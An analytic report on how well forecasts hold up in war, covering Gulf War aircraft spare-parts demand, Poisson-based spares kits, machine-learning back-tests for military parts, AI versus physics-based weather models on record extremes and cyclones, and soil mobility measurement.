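The F-117A, a stealth attack aircraft, flew sorties averaging 5.2 hours in the war, compared with 1.5 hours in peacetime. Its inertial navigation system works out the aircraft's position by adding up its movements, so small errors accumulate on a long flight. In October 1990 the unit reduced the permitted error, and many navigation systems that had been acceptable needed replacing. Mechanics reported a large rise in removals and orders.

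Pyles and Shulman therefore expected the navigation and infrared targeting systems to make up a much larger share of the F-117A's breaks on deployment than at home. They were wrong, even though they knew how the war had gone. The share was almost the same, at 30.6% on deployment and 29.0% at home, counting both Code 2 and Code 3 breaks. Demand for navigation units had risen, but so had demand for everything else, and total breaks per sortie were 0.36 on deployment and 0.29 at home.

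Crews' standards changed as well. F-117A crews usually rated a navigation fault Code 2 in peacetime, but more often Code 3 in the war. Just before the air campaign, senior commanders told crews that there was "nothing on Iraqi soil worth dying for". The break rates of four aircraft types rose soon afterwards, which leads Pyles and Shulman to suspect that some crews became less willing to fly with minor faults. This would be a relationship shift, since the same fault led to a different demand for repairs.

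The break rate of the A-10, a ground-attack aircraft, is harder to explain. It rose soon after the aircraft deployed, but faults at or soon after take-off did not lead crews to abandon more sorties, which suggests that something during the flight was causing the damage. Longer sorties do not explain the increase, because it was largest early on and shrank as sorties grew longer. One officer suggested that crews were firing the gun more often.

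Forecasts of demand for spare parts also depend on whether activity is measured in flying hours or in sorties (individual flights). According to the journal article *Sortie-based aircraft component demand rate to predict requirements*, the Air Force bases its reliability figures for most spare parts on yearly flying hours. The F-117A's figures allow a rough comparison. In the war, each aircraft flew 19 sorties a month instead of 12, so sorties rose by a factor of 1.6. Flying hours rose by a factor of 5.5. If Code 3 breaks per sortie doubled, total breaks rose by a factor of 3.2. A forecast based on flying hours would then have been about 70% too high, and one based on sorties would have covered only half the need.

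### What higher demand does to a kit of spares

The Poisson distribution shows how much such errors matter. It gives the probability of k failures in a period when failures occur independently and at a constant average rate:

P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

Here λ is the average number of failures per period. The Air Force uses this distribution to fill its readiness spares packages, which are kits of parts meant to sustain a unit for 30 days. Aerospace & Defense Technology's *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Predictive Maintenance* (2024) describes the aircraft sustainability model, the 1970s software used for this. The model forecasts failures over 30 days and compares them with the stock to estimate how many requests for parts will go unfilled and how many aircraft the shortages will ground. It then lists the purchases that would keep the most aircraft available for a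 given budget.

Suppose a kit holds eight copies of a part, and average demand in peacetime records is four per 30 days. The kit runs short when units need nine or more in that period.

| Situation | Average demand | Chance that 8 are too few | Average number missing | Stock for a risk of about 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the records | 4 | 2% | 0.03 | 8 |
| Sorties double | 8 | 41% | 1.1 | 14 |
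| Sorties and breaks per sortie both double | 16 | 98% | 8.0 | 24 |

Eight copies are twice the average peacetime demand, but they would almost certainly run out if demand quadrupled. The planner would need 24 copies to keep the risk at about 2%. This is three times the original stock rather than four, because the standard deviation of a Poisson distribution is the square root of its mean, so demand varies less relative to its average as the average rises.

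A wrong average also leads the software to buy the wrong mix of parts. A ninth copy of the part is useful only if units need at least nine. If average demand is four, the chance of that is 2%, so the software would spend the money on something else. If the average is 16, the chance is 98%, and the ninth copy might be one of the best purchases. The F-111s had the opposite problem, since a kit based on peacetime flying would include terrain-following parts they no longer needed.

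Planners can allow for uncertainty about average demand. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that it will match the records, a 25% chance that it will double and a 25% chance that it will quadruple. The risk that eight copies are too few is then 0.5 × 2% + 0.25 × 41% + 0.25 × 98%, or about 36%. They would need 21 copies to bring it back to about 2%. The 25% chances have to come from a judgement about the coming war, because peacetime failure records contain no information about them.

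### Why the aircraft stayed available

Many fighter types flew about twice as many sorties in Desert Storm as in peacetime and broke down about twice as often per sortie, so mechanics faced about four times as many urgent repairs. Most aircraft still stayed ready to fly. During the build-up, more than 75% of each deployed type could carry out a mission, and for most types that share fell by less than five percentage points once the war began. It fell by more than ten points for the F-4G, EF-111A and F-117A.

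The Air Force's wartime goal was also 75%, but it applied to aircraft that could perform all their missions. Pyles and Shulman counted any aircraft that could perform at least one, an easier test. They thought this was fairer because some missions were not part of this war.

They credit ample resources and quick improvisation rather than the forecasts. Most aircraft types had only part of their fleet in the Gulf, so staff could take parts from the aircraft at home. Mechanics spent less time on each repair than in peacetime, and a daily cargo flight brought urgent parts from the United States in little more than a day. The Air Force had also shipped large quantities of supplies based on its forecasts, but these shipments lacked some parts that units needed, and unneeded items took up scarce space on transport aircraft.

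The F-15E, F-111F and F-117A had more trouble because the Air Force had sent nearly all of them to the Gulf, leaving few spares at home to draw on. Repair shops could not keep up with broken jamming pods, which took more than 18 hours to test, and the Air Force sent more pods from home. By the end of the war, some units at home had as few as four working pods. High availability in the Gulf is therefore weak evidence that the forecasts were good. A smaller force with the same forecasts might have had to ground many more aircraft.

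The war also left poor data for future models. The maintenance database was only partly available at bases in the theatre, and mechanics there recorded fewer repairs per sortie than those at home. Interviews and the crews' own reports suggested that repairs per sortie were higher there. A model trained on the repair records could have wrongly predicted that aircraft need fewer repairs per sortie in war. Staff also erased supply transactions from before February 1991 by reusing the computer tapes that held them.

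### Machine learning on A-10C parts

A back-test runs a forecasting method on past records and compares the forecasts with what happened. *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Zhang, Ashpari and Jacques, 2024) describes a back-test done for RAND on parts for the A-10C attack aircraft. The researchers trained several machine-learning models on historical data and compared them with the Air Force's existing software. The study came out in January 2024, so it does not cover models from 2025 and 2026.

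The existing software predicted failures poorly for many parts. The machine-learning model predicted them better and was much more cost-effective. But the existing method, when updated with recent data, came quite close to the machine-learning model. This suggests that much of the gain came from newer data rather than the more complex method.

A small change to the Poisson example shows why an update can help so much. If average demand for the part has risen from four to six since the planners last checked, the true risk that eight copies will run out is 15%, but the software still gives 2%. Planners can correct this by entering the new average, without machine learning.

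In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, analysts had to go through drop-down lists and nested menus in the Air Force's databases to get the data, then clean it up. That was manageable for one aircraft type, but the researchers would want to automate it before extending the method to other fleets. They also advise using AI only to predict failures and keeping the existing software to allocate parts to bases, because dividing the failures among many depots and bases would leave too few cases at each for a model to learn from.

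The models could not estimate very rare failures, which may be more common in war. Aerospace & Defense Technology reports that the researchers suggest penalizing forecasts that are too low more heavily than those that are too high during training. Another option is to predict how long a part will last instead of how many will fail in a month. Either change might make a kit safer, but it would not add information about how parts fail in combat.

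Zhang and colleagues say it is unclear whether kits based on peacetime data would be adequate in war, and they recommend retraining the models regularly so they can adapt. But retraining would come too late for the first kit, because a unit packs it before leaving and expects to rely on it for 30 days. Data from the first weeks of fighting can only improve later shipments.

### Sparse orders for a fighter's generator

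An earlier back-test shows how much forecasts depend on having enough data. *Forecasting Parts Demand Using Service Data and Machine Learning* (Posadas, Kruger and colleagues, 2020), a study done at the consulting company LMI for the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA), covers the generator converter unit of the F/A-18E/F, a Navy fighter. The researchers chose this unit because the Navy ranked it among the components that most reduced the fleet's readiness. It also had more data than most other components, which made it a favourable case for machine learning.

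Repairs to the unit had used 1,419 different parts, but the Navy had ordered most of them on no more than two days between 2009 and 2018. The researchers removed these and the parts that DLA does not forecast, which left 330. The main comparison covered only the 11 that had orders on at least one day in ten.

The test required forecasts eight months ahead, because DLA's suppliers take so long to deliver. It compared seven machine-learning models with five older methods, such as the moving average, over four-week periods from April 2017 to November 2018. The older methods did best for most of the 11 parts. Machine learning did best for two parts according to the study's text, or three according to its final table.

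For the part that the Navy ordered most often, the best older method was wrong by an average of 11 units per period and the best machine-learning model by 14. The real gap may be smaller, because Posadas and colleagues chose the older methods' settings using results from the test period, which a planner in 2017 would not have had. Nearly all the models also underestimated demand, which is more dangerous for an armed force than overestimating it.

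The researchers also warn that a small error can be misleading. For one rarely ordered part, the method with the smallest average absolute error had forecast zero in every period. That measure is always lowest when the forecast equals the median, which is zero for any part that units order in fewer than half of all periods. A planner who followed such a forecast would never stock the part, and an aircraft might wait eight months for it. The stocking rule described earlier uses the upper end of the forecast instead, so a test should measure how accurate that end is.

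Machine learning did better when the team forecast the number of maintenance events instead of orders for each part. Combining all repairs gave about 1,200 events in a typical four-week period, which removed the problem of empty records. A random forest was off by an average of 137 events, or about 11%, compared with 200, or about 17%, for a moving average, the best older method.

That success depended on which data the researchers used for training. The trend in maintenance events had changed three times, in 2013, 2015 and 2016, and they deliberately included the 2015 change, which they could identify in hindsight. When they left it out, all the models did much worse. A planner forecasting in early 2015 would have had no such example to train a model on.

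Planners also have to convert a forecast of maintenance events into a forecast of parts before they can place an order. The team's approach assumes that the average repair always uses the same mix of parts. That assumption can fail when aircraft are flown differently. In the Gulf War, the F-111s still needed repairs after they stopped flying low, but they used fewer terrain-following parts.

### Forecasting work since 2025

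DLA has since returned to machine learning, with modest results. According to Bella, DLA's five older statistical methods result in adequate planning for about 60% of items, too much stock of 20% and too little of another 20%. The armed services know their own plans and send DLA their own forecasts, but these improve on only a quarter of DLA's statistical ones.

In July 2025, DLA revived a 2019 machine-learning method that combines several forecasting algorithms and uses a neural network trained on each item's characteristics. The method showed a 3.5% gain in simulation. Even if that means percentage points, it would only bring DLA's published forecast about level with the naïve forecast that repeats past demand. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different years and samples.

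In July 2025, after simulations with the Army's data on Bradley parts, DLA changed its actual demand plan for the items that seemed to benefit. It intends to monitor the results before extending the work to all Army data. The improvement in practice may be smaller than the 8% in the simulations, because when analysts test thousands of items and keep the ones that improved, some of those items improved by chance and will not do so again.

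Bella wants DLA to hold a forecasting contest, and cites one from 2020 in which competitors predicted 28 days of Walmart sales. Five teams beat the benchmark by 20%. Testing every entry on the same hidden data would compare methods fairly, but DLA should not expect similar gains. Shops sell many of their goods every day, whereas most of DLA's items have an average annual demand of zero, and the agency often has to forecast more than six months ahead.

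The Air Force is at an earlier stage. In August 2026, its officials said that most of their work on AI for maintenance and supply was still experimentation or market research to find where the technology could bring meaningful gains, according to DefenseScoop (2026). *Sortie-based aircraft component demand rate* cites a claim from 2011 that the service's forecast of demand for spare parts was only 19% accurate. That figure is not comparable with DLA's, because organisations measure accuracy differently and forecast different items.

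The services keep trying to predict maintenance needs because the savings could be large. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022), an audit of predictive maintenance (servicing equipment when data suggest it needs it), put Pentagon spending on maintaining weapon systems at nearly $90 billion a year, so a 1% saving would be worth about $900 million. But a method can save that much in peacetime and still fail in a war, because most of the money is spent on routine work.

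### Testing across a break in demand

Back-tests are good for showing whether a new method beats an old one under familiar conditions. Analysts can make them more demanding by ending the training data just before a known disruption. For delivery times, they could train a model on purchases up to the end of 2019 and have it forecast deliveries during the pandemic in 2020 and 2021. For ammunition, they could end the training data just before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

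A forecasting model can look more accurate than it is if analysts choose its test records at random. DLA began its project on delivery times in 2024 and used ten years of purchases, so the data presumably include the pandemic. If analysts test such a model on a random tenth of those purchases, it will have learned from other purchases made in the same months, including the worst months of the pandemic, and its errors will look smaller than they would have been at the time. Dividing the records by date avoids this.

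A simple forecasting method shows what happens at a break. Exponential smoothing, one of the older methods in the LMI study, updates its forecast each month:

new forecast = α × latest demand + (1 − α) × old forecast

Suppose an army uses 100 pallets of shells a month until a war raises demand to 300. An exponential smoothing forecast with α = 0.2 reaches 140 after one month of fighting, 198 after three, 248 after six and 286 after a year. If the factory needs eight months to deliver, shells that the army orders after three months of war arrive in the eleventh month, and the order is about a third too small.

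A short surge causes the opposite error. If demand returns to 100 after six months, an order based on the forecast of 248 arrives in the fourteenth month, when the army needs less than half of it. This could happen with medical supplies in a pandemic if a wave of infections ends before deliveries arrive. The method cannot distinguish a short surge from a long war, and demand may look the same in the first months of both.

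Raising α to 0.6 makes the forecast adapt faster, so it reaches 287 after three months. In quiet years, however, random changes in demand would make the forecast swing about twice as much as with α = 0.2. A back-test on quiet years would therefore favour the slower setting, which does worse when a war starts. Machine-learning models have similar settings, such as how much weight they give to recent data, and analysts who tune them on quiet years risk the same mistake.

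Bella cites a 2023 RAND study that attributed Russia's failures in Ukraine to poor planning, but an army can plan badly even with a good forecast, so those failures don't necessarily show that its forecasts were wrong. Ammunition records can also mislead, because they count the shells an army fired, and gunners who are running out fire fewer than they want to. A model trained on records from a shortage would underestimate how many shells the same army would use with full stocks.

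Passing such a test would show only that a model could handle that particular change in conditions. A model that correctly forecast artillery use in Ukraine from earlier records might be of little use to planners preparing for a naval war in the Pacific, where the main demand could be for missiles, ship repairs and aviation fuel.

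## Weather models tested on events they had not seen

Weather researchers can test a model on a kind of event it has not seen by deleting all events of that kind from its training data, training it again and testing it on them. This experiment changes only what the model can learn from. Analysts who want to test a supply forecast across a break in demand need a war or a pandemic to have caused one, and a war changes the enemy, the flying and the record-keeping all at once.

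### How the two kinds of model compute a forecast

Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It combines old observations with a physics-based model to estimate temperature, wind, pressure and other quantities on a grid with cells up to 28 km wide. FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, describes the atmosphere with 20 such variables and computes

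x(t + 6 hours) = M(x(t), θ),

where x is the state of the atmosphere, M is a neural network and θ stands for its adjustable numbers. Training adjusts θ on pairs of ERA5 states six hours apart. A five-day forecast takes 20 steps, and an early error carries through to the end because each step starts from the model's last output.

A physics-based model also moves forward in steps, but people wrote its rules. Suppose a wind of 10 metres per second blows into a grid cell from a neighbouring cell 28 km away that is 3°C colder. In ten minutes the air travels 6 km, about a fifth of the distance, so the cell cools by about 0.6°C. This rule works at 45°C as well as at 15°C, even if nobody has ever measured 45°C there. These models also use rougher formulas for processes too small for the grid, such as the growth of a single cloud, and those formulas can be wrong in unusual weather.

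The AI model's great advantage is speed. Once trained, it runs 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than a leading physics-based model, according to Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*

### A model trained without strong cyclones

Sun and colleagues studied whether an AI model can learn about the strongest tropical cyclones from weaker ones. Meteorologists rank these storms by wind speed, from Category 1 to Category 5. Stronger storms have lower air pressure at the centre, so the researchers sorted the storms in ERA5 by pressure. They treated storms below 988 hectopascals (hPa) as roughly Category 3 or higher, and those below 970 hPa as Category 5.

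The researchers made five versions of the 1979–2015 training data and trained five copies of FourCastNet on each. They then tested the 25 models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

| Training data | What the researchers removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| Random cut | 25% of the data, but no strong cyclones | About as good as with the full data |
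| No strong cyclones | All data with a tropical storm below 988 hPa, also 25% | Storms barely pass 980 hPa, or weaken |
| None in the Western Pacific | Strong cyclones in that ocean only | Storms there intensify, many to well below 970 hPa |
| None in the North Atlantic | Strong cyclones in that ocean only | Storms there intensify, many to well below 970 hPa |

In September 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 140 km/h in 24 hours. For each version of the training data, the researchers ran 255 forecasts of Lee, using five copies of the model and 51 slightly different starting states. Almost all the forecasts from models trained on the full data or the random cut reached Category 5, about a day late. In every forecast from models trained without strong cyclones, the storm first weakened, then strengthened slowly, and its central pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. A harbour commander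 using those forecasts would have prepared for a Category 3 storm, and nothing in the output would have shown that they were wrong.

The other storms followed the same pattern. When a forecast began a day before the storm's pressure fell below 988 hPa, the model trained without strong cyclones got the first day of strengthening partly right but then predicted no more. When the forecast began a day after, the predicted storm weakened back towards the pressures in the training data. A few runs reached 970 hPa, but only because the computation was becoming unstable.

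An ordinary back-test could not have shown why a model missed a Category 5 storm. The storm may have been unusually hard to predict, or the model may have had too little data of any kind. All the versions faced the same storms, which rules out the first explanation. The random cut removed just as much data and did no harm, which rules out the second.

An ordinary back-test might have missed the failure, because the model trained without strong cyclones matched the others on global weather, on Category 1 and 2 storms and on the paths of the Category 5 storms. A buyer who compared average scores would have had no reason to prefer one model over another.

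### Why storms from another ocean helped

The training data without strong tropical cyclones still contained many pressures below 988 hPa, because winter storms outside the tropics reach them too. Those examples did not help the model forecast strong tropical cyclones, because the two kinds of storm are driven by different processes. Winter storms draw their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones are driven by heat from condensing water, so the relationship between pressure and wind is different.

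Training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help, because the same process drives them everywhere. The models trained without Western Pacific examples did about as well as the full model on three of the 13 Western Pacific storms. They did worse on the other ten, perhaps because they had fewer strong storms to learn from.

An army can likewise ask whether a new theatre is new to the model or only to the army. A global weather model has decades of data for every desert and mountain range, so an army deploying to the Arctic for the first time can use a model already trained on Arctic winters. Supply models seldom have such data, although an ally that has operated on similar ground might be able to provide some. The comparison does not extend to a new enemy, because two armies may fight quite differently, whereas cyclones in two oceans obey the same physics.

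Sun and colleagues think adding simulated strong storms to the training data is more promising than building more physics into FourCastNet. In a real cyclone, the wind around the centre balances the pull of the low pressure. FourCastNet's forecasts broke this balance within about 200 km of the centre, but about as badly when it was trained on the full data as when strong cyclones were left out. The researchers therefore attribute its failure on strong cyclones more to the missing examples than to the missing balance. A physics-based model could supply the extra storms, though how to insert them into realistic global weather is still unsolved. Simulating an enemy would be a different problem, because an enemy's behaviour doesn't follow known equations as a storm's does.

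The experiment covers one model and one kind of event. The team chose FourCastNet over newer models that need more computing power because training even a single copy of it took about a week on four high-end processors. They conjecture that the result also holds for the newer models, because those models learn in much the same way. The result may also differ for other kinds of weather. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) extends the design to rainfall by training a storm generator without 96 extreme storm episodes, including Hurricane Harvey.

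### Record heat, cold and wind

Retraining is too expensive for most large models, but researchers can look for real events that lie outside the training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied A-10C parts for RAND, did this for five AI models in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. The models were GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei, Fuxi from a team in Shanghai, and versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather set up for daily forecasting. They compared the models with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast.

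A record here is a value higher or lower than any in ERA5 for the same grid cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. A mild day in January can therefore set a heat record. The researchers counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land outside Antarctica in 2020. These records are far from independent, because one heatwave can set records in hundreds of neighbouring cells.

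Across all of 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three main AI models forecast wind better. For record-breaking weather, however, HRES had smaller errors than every AI model at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest in the first few days and shrank after the fifth. The team found the same pattern in 2018.

The AI models also forecast too few records, and the ones they did forecast were too mild. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts for each place were loosely capped. HRES had about the same error for cold records of any size and tended to underestimate the largest heat and wind records only slightly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

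Part of this pattern would appear even if the models perfectly forecast the mean of all the weather that might occur. The AI models in this test give a single forecast, and their training rewards small average errors, which pushes that forecast towards the mean. Suppose the record is 42°C and the chances for Friday are 70% for 38°C, 20% for 43°C and 10% for 47°C. The mean is 39.9°C, so a perfect forecast of the mean is below the record, although the chance of breaking it is 30%. That forecast is 3.1°C too low if Friday reaches 43°C and 7.1°C too low if it reaches 47°C. The error grows with the margin by which the record is broken, even without any failure to extrapolate.

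HRES, by contrast, computes one possible course of the weather rather than an average, so it will sometimes forecast 47°C on a day that reaches only 38°C. A test that includes only record-breaking days does not count such errors.

### Misses and false alarms

Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem and ran further checks, including one on days when the models forecast a record. HRES still did better. Zhang and a second team then examined the scoring more closely in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a newer model, Aurora, on the weather of 2022, and counted both the records each model missed and the records it forecast that did not occur.

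| Model | Heat records missed | Heat-record forecasts that were false alarms | Wind records missed | Wind-record forecasts that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 47% | 65% | 62% | 62% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 91% | 68% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 90% | 36% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 96% | 76% |

Which model is best depends on how much each kind of mistake matters. HRES performed best when the researchers scored only the days on which a record was broken. But at longer lead times it did much worse than all three AI models on a score that can weight a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size.

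Neither score necessarily reflects what matters to a commander. Hot air is thin, so helicopters can lift less in it. A missed heat record may leave them unable to carry the planned load, while a false alarm means they carry less than they could. For every 100 heat records in these figures, HRES missed 47 and raised 99 false alarms, while Aurora missed 73 and raised 11. HRES had 26 fewer misses but 88 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if a miss does more than about three times as much harm as a false alarm. For wind records, the threshold is about twice as much harm. The studies measure errors in degrees and metres per second, and none of them examined how a forecast affected a military decision, so planners have to estimate the harm themselves.

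A user can also catch more records by accepting more false alarms. Biegert and colleagues found that the models' forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind, and that the models differed mainly in how readily they forecast one. If Aurora's forecasts usually fall 2°C short on record days, a weather officer could treat any forecast within 2°C of the record as a warning.

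The results also depend on the reference data. Zhang and colleagues mostly scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's own daily analysis of the weather. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid and scored all the models against the same data. For two-day forecasts of heat and cold records, the three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when ERA5 was the reference, but larger errors when the daily analysis was. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either reference. The evidence favouring HRES over these AI models is therefore stronger for wind than for temperature, at least when a record has actually been broken.

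### Newer models that forecast probabilities

In *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, a Carbon Brief article (Tandon, 2026), Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher at Uppsala University, says the AI models in Zhang's first test belong to an "older generation". Newer models produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts showing different ways the weather might develop. If 15 of 50 forecasts break the record, the ensemble gives a 30% chance of a record, which a single averaged forecast could hide.

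*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble of 50 forecasts. The comparison covered land temperatures in 2022, forecast up to five days ahead. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for GenCast. For these records, the average of each AI ensemble was typically off by 1.4 to 2.9°C, compared with 2.8 to 4.1°C for the physics-based ensemble.

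The temperature in London broke the local record on 19 July 2022. All the physics-based forecasts were too cool, even 12 hours ahead, but the AI ensembles, especially GenCast, gave a substantial chance of temperatures near the one that occurred.

The team easily repaired much of the physics-based ensemble's weakness with a standard statistical correction fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019. The share of records above every forecast fell to between 9% and 16%. This resembles the back-test on A-10C parts, where fresh data brought the old method close to machine learning. The AI ensembles still did better on the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (counted as 1 or 0). For heat records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on the raw physics-based ensemble by 24%, while the corrected ensemble improved on the raw one by 14%.

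The advantage was smaller when the researchers checked the forecasts against thermometers at 5,778 weather stations. Half of the station records were higher than every AI forecast, while 62% to 63% were higher than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble. A forecast for a grid cell many kilometres wide cannot show the heat that a unit in one valley will face.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind in 2022, and also on weather far beyond the old records. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18% to 34% better than the physics-based one for heat at the level of the record, and 55% to 62% better for heat two standard deviations beyond it. The larger gain is limited evidence that AI can extrapolate, because only 28 cases of such heat occurred, some of them probably in neighbouring cells on the same day. Most of the gain came from days without extreme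 heat, because the physics-based ensemble forecast it about eight times too often. When the heat occurred, WeatherNext 2 was 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble.

The AI ensembles again did less well on wind. Three of them beat the physics-based ensemble at the level of the record, but two of those no longer did so for the most extreme winds at longer lead times. The fourth, a small version of GenCast, did worse than the physics-based ensemble throughout. On heat records, three AI ensembles beat the physics-based one when ERA5 was the reference. When the daily analysis was used instead, they did worse than it at most lead times, though they still beat it for more extreme heat.

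These results go against Zhang and colleagues' prediction that the newer models would probably fail on record-breaking weather in the same way, but they do not contradict the cyclone experiment. A temperature that is new for one place in July may be common a thousand kilometres to the south, so a model trained on the whole globe may already have learned from similar weather. Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones worldwide from the training data, and nobody has yet tested the newer ensembles in a comparable way.

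### Cyclone paths and peak winds

Even before the new ensembles, AI models had forecast the paths of cyclones well but their strength poorly. Large-scale winds steer a cyclone, and these winds are common in the training data even when the storm itself is exceptional. Results for other kinds of events have been mixed. In a talk reviewing earlier studies, Zhang and colleagues reported that AI models forecast the 2021 North American winter storm well but did worse than HRES on that year's Pacific Northwest heatwave.

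Newer AI ensembles have widened their lead in forecasting storm paths. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) scored how much probability each ensemble gave to the places where a storm then went. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, outscored ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, and the operational GenCast did so on 78%. Both AI models also placed the areas of strongest wind more accurately. But their peak winds were too weak for much of the forecast, while the ECMWF ensemble's stayed within 10% of the reference on average.

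The AI forecast would help a fleet commander choose which way to sail, but a base commander judging whether hangars will hold should also look at the physics-based forecast. The study covers only storms that formed, so it doesn't show how often the AI models forecast cyclones that never form.

### Running both kinds side by side

Weather services have so far mostly added AI models to their physics-based ones. In December 2025 the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) put three AI-based systems into daily operation. One produces a single global forecast, another produces an ensemble of 31 forecasts, and the third is a hybrid that combines those 31 with the 31 from NOAA's physics-based ensemble. NOAA said the hybrid did better than either ensemble alone on most measures. It also said the single AI forecast improved predictions of cyclone paths but worsened predictions of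 cyclone strength, which matches what Chalumeau's team found for other models.

Combining two forecasts helps most when they make different mistakes. If each has a typical error σ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the typical error of their average is

σ × √((1 + ρ) / 2).

If two forecasts each have a typical error (standard deviation) of 2°C, their average has a typical error of 1.4°C when the errors are unrelated, but 1.95°C when the errors have a correlation of 0.9. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models tend to go wrong on the same record events, perhaps because they share training data. Averaging an AI forecast with a physics-based one is therefore likely to help more than averaging it with a second AI forecast.

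Pooling AI and physics-based forecasts can also hide a warning when the weather is unprecedented. Suppose a pool contains equal numbers of each, and 40% of the physics-based forecasts show a destructive storm but none of the AI forecasts do. The pooled chance is 20%, so a commander who acts only above 25% will do nothing. A weather officer who looks at the two sets separately will see that they disagree. In the cyclone experiment, nothing in the AI model's output showed that it was failing, so a physics-based forecast beside it would have been one of the few available warnings.

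Tandon reported that Erich Fischer, one of the scientists behind the record test, called the results a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly. Schultz, a computing specialist at the University of Cologne who was not involved in the study, thought the results justified the continued cost of running physics-based models.

Less is public about military weather services. The US Air Force and Navy have long run their own physics-based global models. MIT Lincoln Laboratory built a machine-learning system for the Air Force that uses satellite images, lightning reports and model output to estimate radar-like pictures of rain where there is no radar. The Navy's and the Army's research offices helped fund the cyclone experiment. Their funding shows an interest in the limits of AI forecasts, but it doesn't show how accurate such forecasts are in military use.

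Armed forces could also run civilian models themselves. NVIDIA has released FourCastNet 3, and Chalumeau and colleagues used it to produce 15-day forecasts in about one minute each on one type of data-centre processor. Even with a poor connection, a headquarters with a few of these processors could produce its own ensemble of forecasts, as long as it received a starting state from a weather centre.

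### When observations stop arriving

The starting state is the weak point in a war. Weather centres compute it by correcting a recent short forecast with new observations from stations, balloons, ships, aircraft and satellites. For a single temperature, the correction is

start = f + w × (o − f), with w = σf² / (σf² + σo²),

where f is the short forecast, o is the observation, and σf and σo are their typical errors. Suppose the forecast for a valley is 10°C with a typical error of 2°C, and a station there reports 14°C with a typical error of 1°C. The weight w is then 0.8 and the starting value is 13.2°C, with a typical error of 0.9°C. If shelling has destroyed the station, the starting value stays at 10°C and its typical error at 2°C.

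War reduces the number of weather observations. Stations lose power or are captured, governments keep their measurements secret, and airliners, which report wind and temperature as they fly, avoid the area. Ukraine closed its airspace to civil flights in February 2022. Satellites still cover the region, but they measure some conditions less directly than thermometers or weather balloons do.

A poorer starting analysis affects both AI and physics-based models, because most AI models still start from the analysis that a physics-based system produces, as Wessel and colleagues point out. An army that switched to an AI model would still have this problem and might add another, since the model learned from starting states of peacetime quality and poorer ones would differ from its training data. The first models that forecast directly from observations are appearing. They would not depend on the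 physics-based analysis, but a gap in the station network would still leave them without some of their input.

None of the tests above covers this case. Sun and colleagues varied the starting state, but only by a tenth of the differences within ECMWF's own set of analyses. The tests on records did not compare forecasts made with and without particular observations. An enemy could also feed in false reports, and research published in 2025 found that manipulated observations can distort AI weather forecasts.

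Weather centres already measure how much observations improve a forecast by leaving some out and running the forecast again. A military service could do the same for a likely theatre by leaving out every station and aircraft report from inside it and recomputing the starting states for a past season. It could then run an AI model and a physics-based model from each starting state, and check the forecasts against the omitted observations to see which model lost more accuracy.

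## Terrain and mobility predictions tested on the ground

Even with a correct rain forecast, a supply officer still has to work out whether a loaded truck can cross a field afterwards. That depends on the soil, the slope, the truck and how many trucks have already crossed. Engineers can check mobility predictions far more easily than forecasts of wartime demand, because they can measure the soil and drive a vehicle over it, but only on ground they can reach.

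### Measuring the soil and the vehicle

The basic instrument is the cone penetrometer, a rod with a steel cone at its tip. The standard cone has a 30-degree point and a base area of half a square inch. An engineer pushes it into the soil at a steady rate and divides the force by the base area to get the cone index. If the push takes 50 pounds of force, the cone index is 100.

Vehicles weaken many wet soils as they pass, so engineers also test how much strength a soil keeps. ERDC (2016), a technical note from the US Army's Engineer Research and Development Center, describes the procedure. An engineer puts a soil sample under a 2.5-pound hammer, drops the hammer on it 100 times from a height of 12 inches and compares the sample's cone index before and after. The share that remains is the remoulding index, and

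rating cone index = cone index × remoulding index.

A soil with a cone index of 100 that keeps 60% of its strength has a rating cone index of 60.

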